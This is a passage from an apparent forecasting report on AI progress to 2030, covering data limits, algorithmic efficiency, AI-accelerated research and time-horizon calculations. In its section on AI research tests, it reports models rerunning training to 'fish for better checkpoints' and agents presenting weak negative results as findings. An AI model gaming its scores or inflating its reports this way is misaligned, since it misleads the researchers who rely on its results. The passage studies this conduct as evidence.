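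Tasks also become obsolete as models improve, and their replacements have to be harder, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. If the time horizon keeps doubling every few months, developers will need tasks that would take a person weeks or months, and an expert may need a long time just to confirm that such a task is possible.

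The supply of tasks is also uneven. Code and mathematics have the most, and the number for office work, such as expense reports and customer records, is growing quickly. Forethought notes that coding data is abundant while data showing good research taste is scarce. More spending will not easily correct this, because work that requires research taste is so hard to grade. Developers can instead pay experts to demonstrate their work, but experts can only demonstrate what they know how to do. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

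### Copyright and specialist records

Copyright could shrink the supply of text, and rights holders have sued developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. That is more than it had discussed spending per year on training environments, but a company of its size can afford it.

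If courts elsewhere went much further and made half the usable text unavailable, the stock would run out eight months sooner by the formula above. The effect on competition could be larger, since the Government Office for Science warns that restricted access to good data could concentrate the market among developers with enough resources. A scenario about strict copyright law should therefore change who can build frontier models more than how capable they are.

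Specialist records, by contrast, often have no substitute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relied on existing databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Many sciences have nothing comparable, and the Government Office for Science notes that AlphaFold's approach can't simply be transferred to them. The Office expects the availability of datasets in healthcare, science and public administration to matter more as developers use up public data.

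Some of these records already exist, and developers need only permission to use them. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic covering biology workflows. Other companies resist. Amazon, for example, has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Developers can get around such a block by building a replica of the site, but they can't replicate a hospital's patient records. Other records don't exist yet, and developers can only wait for them. If patients start a new treatment in 2027, their five-year results won't exist by 2030.

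### Data for robots

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Online videos show people folding laundry, but not how hard they grip the cloth or what commands a robot's motors would need. Someone has to operate a robot, or wear sensors, to record that information.

A thousand robots, each recording eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would produce 2 million hours of recordings annually. At 30 tokens per second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues use for video, that is about 0.2 trillion tokens, or a hundredth of the text used for most of the K2-Horizon models. Tokens are a crude measure of what a robot can learn from a recording, but closing a gap of that size would take a very large fleet.

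Simulation can provide far more practice, but it helps only if what the robot learns there works on real objects. Robots can also collect data as they work, as driverless taxis already do. But few people will buy a household robot until it is useful, and it may not become useful until many are in homes collecting data. Robots are more likely to start in factories and warehouses, where they need a narrower range of skills to be worth buying.

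### Which domains a shortage would hold back

Data is unlikely to limit progress in software engineering, mathematics or attacks on computer networks before 2030, because developers can keep building tasks in these domains and score attempts automatically. It is only slightly more likely to limit progress in routine office work. General language ability should also keep improving, though more slowly in languages with little written text.

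The risk of a data shortage is greatest in medicine, experimental science, physical work and jobs that depend on judgement. In a capability profile, a shortage should lower the scores for these domains and leave the others roughly unchanged. Such a shortage is consistent with Digital-Only AI, the OECD variant with weak robotics, and with the Government Office for Science's slowest trajectory, in which specialised work lacks good datasets.

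In the Office's middle trajectory, AI automates much of AI research, but high-quality data increasingly limits the returns. If AI can't learn research judgement because there are too few examples, progress would slow even in domains with plenty of data. An algorithm that learned from as few examples as a person does would ease most of these limits, although it couldn't supply measurements that nobody has made.

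## Testing whether algorithms will limit progress

The Government Office for Science attributes the slowdown in the slowest of its three trajectories partly to "limitations to current architectures". This could mean that developers find fewer ways to get more out of each unit of compute, which would slow progress almost everywhere. It could also mean that one ability, such as lasting learning, needs a method nobody has invented yet, while everything else keeps improving. A scenario writer should decide about each possibility separately, because the evidence for them differs and they would produce differently shaped trajectories.

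### How researchers measure efficiency

A method's algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it needs to reach a given result. Researchers express an improvement in efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is 4. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer that adopts the new method and doubles its actual compute has eight times as much effective compute as before.

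Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that compute requirements halve about every eight months, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the compute requirement could fall over time. Their estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months per halving, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

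The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which is false. Anson Ho later acknowledged, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Comparing pairs of models is no more reliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one comparison over a year gives a 240-million-fold gain in compute efficiency.

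Newer estimates are mostly higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that shared algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimated that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

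That last figure measures how quickly other developers can catch up, not how quickly the frontier moves. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar performance for much less compute, but only after someone has built the large one. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. A scenario writer can use catch-up rates to decide who has access to capable AI, but they're a poor guide to how capable the best model will be.

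Better data also accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this in September 2026 by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and its largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. The result still ties algorithmic progress to the limit on data, because developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock of text only so far.

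| Source | Period | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Compute for a fixed level of text prediction | 2.8× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, in small models | 1.57× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Compute for a fixed score on a knowledge test | About 3.5× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute to match an earlier model | 16–60× |
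| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

Pooling such figures doesn't remove the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but the fastest was more than ten times the slowest on a logarithmic scale, so the evidence allows little more precision than "several-fold a year".

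### Gains that appear only at large scale

The lowest of Tadepalli's four rates, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. It comes from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). For that paper, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual improvements to try to find out which inventions had produced the historical gain. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold one.

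Most of the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate was still unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs at several scales. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, the design behind current language models, can relate any word directly to any earlier one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

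At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold from the switch to transformers and another 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and data. The other changes included in the study add only 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures extrapolate a long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 level of about 10^22. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models.

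If this is right, much of the apparent yearly progress came from using more compute with the same few inventions. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters by comparing one series of ever-larger transformers with two older designs. The efficiency of the series grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers. A scaling law for transformers already includes the benefit of making them larger, so a scenario writer who adds the historical efficiency trend to such a law may count part of the gain twice.

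### Whether researchers need large experiments

Progress could depend on compute in another way if researchers need large experiments to discover better algorithms. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that they do. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 because their models were too small for memory to be a problem. It later became important in large models. Josephson's team found that three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times in a small model, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for the transformer at large scale.

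*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the original research papers. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. The list includes the transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The transformer is the best example of an invention that brings gains at scale, and finding it didn't require a large experiment.

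Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that an idea holds up in larger models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Epoch AI. The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median experiment would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, but the 100,000-chip cluster in the compute section's example could run about 350 experiments of that size in 100 days.

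Josephson is probably right that companies with more compute have an advantage in research, but the leading companies could still run very many experiments if chip growth slowed. Dependence on scale is a bigger concern for 2030 than the compute needed for discovery, because a company can't get the benefit of a large model from a small one.

### How a compute slowdown could count twice

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold, and then growth in training compute falls to twofold a year. If efficiency gains don't depend on compute, they continue at the old rate and soften the slowdown in effective compute. If they come entirely from using more compute, they slow in the same proportion as training compute, so effective compute slows for both reasons.

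| Case | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 20 months |
| Efficiency independent of compute | 2× | 3× | 6× | 31 months |
| Efficiency dependent on compute | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 47 months |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. It forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend, assuming AI doesn't set off rapid self-improvement.

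Some recent evidence suggests that the full double effect is too pessimistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by focusing on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also thinks better data is more likely than scale to explain the gains of 2025, when training compute grew little. Some of this progress may have been a one-off benefit from a new stage of training, so a scenario writer should calculate both cases and use them as a range.

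In its scenarios with more adoption and job displacement, the Government Office for Science assumes that the world's chip capacity and pretraining efficiency both keep growing exponentially. If efficiency gains depend on chip capacity, a department that tests slower chip growth would have to lower the efficiency gains too.

### Reasoning training as a new method

Training models to reason step by step is the most recent new method to change what AI could do. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by the same amount as if they had used about ten times more pretraining compute. At 2.8-fold a year, a tenfold gain would normally take a little over two years. The models use more compute to answer each question, so some of the computing moved from training to use.

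The improvement was uneven. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

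Reasoning training also depended on better models. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and Millidge points out that pretrained models had become good enough to provide them. The same training probably wouldn't have worked on GPT-2. A method for some other missing ability might already exist but not work until models improve, so it is hard to predict from research papers alone when that ability will arrive. Once a method works, it can spread fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, with less training compute.

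### What models do instead of continual learning

Continual learning is a good test of whether another new method is needed, because an employee who never learned from experience would be of limited use in most jobs. Developers freeze a model's parameters when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot's apparent memory is a separate store of notes that the model can consult.

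The simplest substitute for learning is to give the model a long record of its earlier work to reread. This keeps every detail until the record exceeds what the model can read at once, but each rereading takes compute. Notes are shorter, so they take less compute to reread. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests leading models with a notepad that they update as they work, and with a playbook that they revise after each task. An experienced negotiator's sense of when to stop talking is much harder to write down than a client's preference for invoices in euros.

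Periodic retraining can build skills into the model itself, but it can also erase others. Models still lack a reliable way to improve from a few experiences, keep what they already knew, replace outdated facts and ignore misleading feedback. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an October survey, concludes that current agents repeat the same errors and can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

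The most relevant test results come from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published the same month. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels. An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, which builds on the experience it has gained. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

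An agent that fails the first level also loses the other four, so these scores look worse than they are. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached would finish about 24% of tasks and clear about 46% of levels, close to the actual result. Later levels may be harder, so agents could be learning even if their pass rate stays steady. They may also fail because they lack professional skill, rather than because they don't learn. The exam is good evidence that agents struggle with long sequences of related work, but weaker evidence about why.

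### Whether current designs have a ceiling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so it has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton also calls models' tendency to forget old skills "totally curable" with a new algorithm. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in both claims. If they are right, today's methods limit progress, but new algorithms might soon remove that limit.

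Others do not expect algorithms to limit progress soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, presented a discussion with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill under the line "We're nowhere near the ceiling." *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models that learn by changing their own parameters may be closer than most people assume. Long records, notes and frequent retraining may also work well enough for most jobs that such models are not needed.

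Several earlier claims about limits on AI capability have proved wrong. The Government Office for Science cites 2025 research on possible fundamental limits of transformers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems without using tools, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Claude Opus 5 also raised the score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 roughly fourfold, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the maximum.

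The Office also wrote in June that general-purpose systems struggle to produce original insights. This claim no longer holds for problems with checkable answers, as Claude's 3-SAT algorithm shows, but it still fits the evidence on open-ended research, where Epoch AI's two models fell far short of a human invention. No 2026 result overturns the claim about lasting learning in the same way.

These results don't prove that the transformer has no limits. Leading companies rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how much changes in architecture contribute to a new model's performance. A model can also overcome a limit on what it can work out in a single step by writing out its reasoning. A scenario writer should therefore ask whether the whole system, including its tools and notes, can do the task.

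### A bend or a plateau

If efficiency gains slow down, AI keeps improving in most domains, but each further step takes longer. The scenario writer needs to say when progress begins to slow, by how much, and whether slower compute growth is part of the cause.

A missing method produces a plateau, then a jump once the method is found, but only in the abilities that depend on it. In a capability profile, knowledge and learning might stay at 3 until 2029 and then rise to 4 within a year, while language and vision improve throughout. An overall index could hide the plateau entirely. The Office's trajectories already differ on knowledge and learning. In the slowest, AI learns a little during deployment but doesn't retain skills. In the middle one, AI relies on stored knowledge and regular retraining. AI learns continuously only in the fastest.

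Nobody can predict when the jump will come, but past changes give a rough idea of how often new methods arrive. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* counts at least four changes in the dominant approach to language models in the eight years to July 2026. If such changes came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next four years would be about one in seven. However, none of the earlier changes solved lasting learning, so the next one may not either.

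A jump would also take time to affect workplaces. Reasoning training improved models before their release, but a model that learns on the job would need time at work to improve. If the method arrived in 2029, a hospital might see little difference until its system had worked there for several months. Progress would be faster if developers could combine the lessons from thousands of hospitals, but they would need permission to use what the system had learned from patients' records.

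## Testing whether AI can speed up its own development

The last three sections covered how much progress compute, data and algorithms would allow, and mostly took the amount of research work as given. But AI now does a growing share of AI research. If that makes research faster, and faster research produces AI that is better at research, progress could accelerate even without extra chips.

How much AI speeds up its own development largely determines whether a scenario belongs in the middle of the capability scale or at the top. The Government Office for Science assumes that AI automates much of AI research in both its middle and its fastest trajectory. In the middle trajectory, that research yields diminishing returns, and progress continues without accelerating sharply. In the fastest, each generation of AI helps build a better one sooner. The leading AI companies could look much the same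 in 2028 under either trajectory.

### How the loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps:

1. A more capable model does more research work, or better work.
2. The extra work raises total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better methods, and so a more capable model.

AI can help improve AI for years without progress accelerating. Progress accelerates only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The growing workforce of AI researchers also needs enough chips to run its experiments without waiting.

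A simple formula describes the returns to research:

g = R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, g is its growth rate and R is research effort. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which Tadepalli calls stepping on toes. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, so R is proportional to A, and g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The table shows how the size of the gap between λ and β affects the pace of progress if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

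| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 45 months |
| 0 | The same | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 121 months |

A feedback loop that barely accelerates saves only 15 months over ten doublings, so a scenario with a take-off before 2030 has to assume a loop that accelerates strongly. No one can confirm or rule out such a loop by measuring λ and β, because estimates of software progress still differ several-fold.

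### The part of the work that stays slow

AI doesn't yet do all the research, and whatever it can't do limits the gain from the rest. If AI makes a share s of the work m times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

If AI makes 80 hours of a 100-hour research job ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours don't change, so the whole job takes 28 hours and is done about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold.

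Raising AI's share of the work to 95% at the same tenfold speed gives an overall speed-up of 6.9, with a ceiling of 20 however fast AI becomes. Once AI is much faster than people at its part of the work, widening that part helps more than speeding it up further. In Tadepalli's model, better technology does both, because it lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

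The formula also shows why impressive figures about coding can mislead. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if coding had become eight times faster, and had previously taken up half of all research time, research as a whole would have become only about 1.8 times faster.

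To estimate AI's share, a scenario writer needs a list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI has drafted a first version with over sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The formula also requires each task's share of working time, because a task that takes a researcher ten minutes a week barely slows the work down, even if it matters a great deal to the result.

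### Whether extra labour can replace compute

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments among the inputs that could limit how much AI speeds up its own development, alongside human labour, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data. How much a shortage of experiments would matter depends on whether extra thinking can make up for it. For example, a researcher with more time might design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one.

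Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher it is, the more easily one input replaces another. A common production function for research effort, here giving labour L and compute K equal weight, is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

All three quantities start at 1. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute for experiments stays the same.

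| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

When σ is close to 0, extra labour barely raises research effort without more chips. At 0.5, extra labour raises it modestly at first, then hardly at all. At 1 or above, adding labour can keep raising research effort indefinitely, though each addition helps less.

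The case of σ = 1 also shows how limited compute makes acceleration harder. Research effort then grows only with the square root of labour, so on a fixed number of chips the loop accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, β would have to be below 0.3. In practice, the number of chips is also growing, which helps progress continue even if the loop isn't strong enough to accelerate by itself.

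*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The baseline model suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ at about 0, which would make them strong complements.

The disagreement is about what counts as enough compute. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many chips. If useful experiments stay the same size, it can run 100 times as many. But if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest model, and models have also grown 100-fold, it can run no more than before. As discussed in the previous section, Barnett found that about half of past inventions could have been developed with little compute, but the benefits of some methods appear only in large models.

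Whitfill and Wu also had little data, especially on research compute and wages. No company had yet increased its research labour tenfold without a matching increase in chips, so estimates for that case had to be extrapolated from past data. The events of 2026 are a more direct test.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The assessment lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny (2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR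 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

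Reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure could reflect Anthropic's older scores being too low, or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

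METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, which it said could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For scenario writers, the finding that progress has accelerated therefore deserves more trust than the 80% share.

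Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The agreement is only weak confirmation because both organisations used Anthropic's data.

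### What a doubled pace implies about labour and compute

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of all progress comes from better software and half from growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour.

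Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about these shares. The figure today may be about ten, because months of faster research have used up the easier improvements. At that speed, every researcher would do ten days' work in a day. A company would achieve less by hiring ten times as many people, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, but this figure deserves caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

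Davidson thinks the doubled pace refutes the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If research were strictly limited by its supply of chips, a surge in labour would have made little difference while compute grew at its old rate. But progress accelerated, so σ is probably not close to 0, contrary to Whitfill and Wu's alternative model.

The evidence doesn't settle whether compute will become a bottleneck later. In the production function above, a twelvefold rise in labour multiplies research effort by about 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by about 3.5 if σ is 1. Cotra's calculation requires software progress to have become two to three times faster, which lies between those figures. If σ is close to 0.5, Anthropic already has most of the gain that extra labour can bring. If it is close to 1, another tenfold rise in labour would roughly triple research effort again.

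Davidson accepts that compute could still become the limit, and says many better methods might work only in larger training runs. METR reported seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### Two tests of AI working alone

METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, in which two models achieved 15% and 2% of a human method's gain. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, without internet access, to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. The human method used for comparison was a recent invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

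On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably, and the figure falls to 15% after correcting for that. Sol also appears to have copied older methods rather than invented a new one. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, although their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

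Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

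Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, and rejected both submissions with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

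The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money they had for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

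Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result is therefore probably not specific to one model, though it doesn't show how today's strongest internal models would do.

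### How these findings fit together

At Anthropic, people can choose the projects, give AI the parts it does well and discard its failures. Nobody did this for the agents in the other two tests. METR's own assessment also found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

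AI can speed up research a great deal even if it fails at whole projects. Suppose choosing hypotheses and judging evidence take 8% of a researcher's time, and AI can't do either. If AI makes the other 92% of the work 50 times faster, the researcher works about ten times faster overall. The same AI working alone would still pursue poor ideas and misjudge its results.

Such a large gain is possible only if people can check AI's work quickly. Inflated write-ups slow this checking, because someone has to trace each claimed improvement back to the experiments. This is a reason to doubt that the true uplift is as high as ten, and METR's lower estimates of the pace of progress would not require an uplift that high.

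The measures also differ, since Anthropic's index covers well-specified tasks. AI improves fastest on these tasks, so a doubled pace there doesn't mean research judgement is improving twice as fast. The two tests also used public models, while Anthropic's researchers may have had stronger ones.

METR's estimate makes it plausible that AI will soon take over more research tasks. But the other tests show that AI still lacks some abilities, and until it acquires them, AI development will still depend on people, which will limit its speed.

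### What to assume for 2030

In a low case, AI remains an excellent research assistant, but people still choose the questions and judge the answers. If that leaves a fifth of the work at human speed, labour can become at most five times as productive. Under Cotra's assumptions about compute, and if half of progress comes from software, software progress would be at most 2.2 times faster and overall progress about 1.6 times faster. This gain fades as improvements get harder to find. By 2030 progress could return to its pace before October 2025, or be slower if growth in compute also slows. METR's central estimate is higher than 1.6, but that figure is well within its range.

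A middle-case scenario can have AI doing nearly all the research, as long as each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if no further acceleration follows. If that pace began in 2027 and lasted through 2030, those four years would bring eight to twelve years of progress at the old rate. METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at roughly twice the old rate. A trend measured in 2026 therefore already includes much of this speed-up, and doubling it to account for automated research would count that part twice.

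A high case requires AI to acquire research judgement and the loop to accelerate strongly despite limited compute. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but a high case doesn't depend on that date. If the strongest loop in the first table began in mid-2028, software efficiency would double ten times by early 2030. That would be enough for the Government Office for Science's fastest trajectory if more efficient software also brought the missing cognitive abilities. It wouldn't necessarily give AI top scores for physical work, because someone would still have to build the robots and record how they handle objects.

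## Calculating capability trajectories to 2030

A scenario writer who expects AI to keep its present pace, or expects research to speed up or chips to run short, can turn that expectation into a curve. The simplest curve assumes a constant doubling time:

H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the initial time horizon, d is the doubling time in months, and t is the number of months since the start. The arithmetic is easy, but justifying the inputs is much harder because small changes to them produce very different scenarios for 2030.

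### The OECD's four curves

Hobbs and colleagues give a worked example in an annex to their OECD scenarios. They start from METR's estimate that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, and from the seven-month doubling time METR found for software tasks. They then make a different assumption about later doublings in each scenario.

Two of the assumptions need a second formula, because the doubling time changes. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

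t = d(r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

With r = 1.3, the first doubling takes 7 months, the next 9.1 and the one after that 11.8, or 28 months for all three. Solving for n gives the horizon at any date:

H = H0 × (1 + (r − 1)t/d)^(ln 2 / ln r)

The table compares the results of these formulas after 56 months with the results that Hobbs and colleagues printed for mid-2030.

| Scenario | Assumption | Recalculated | Printed |
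|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Plateau at twice the starting horizon | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes 7 months | 585 hours | 24 days |
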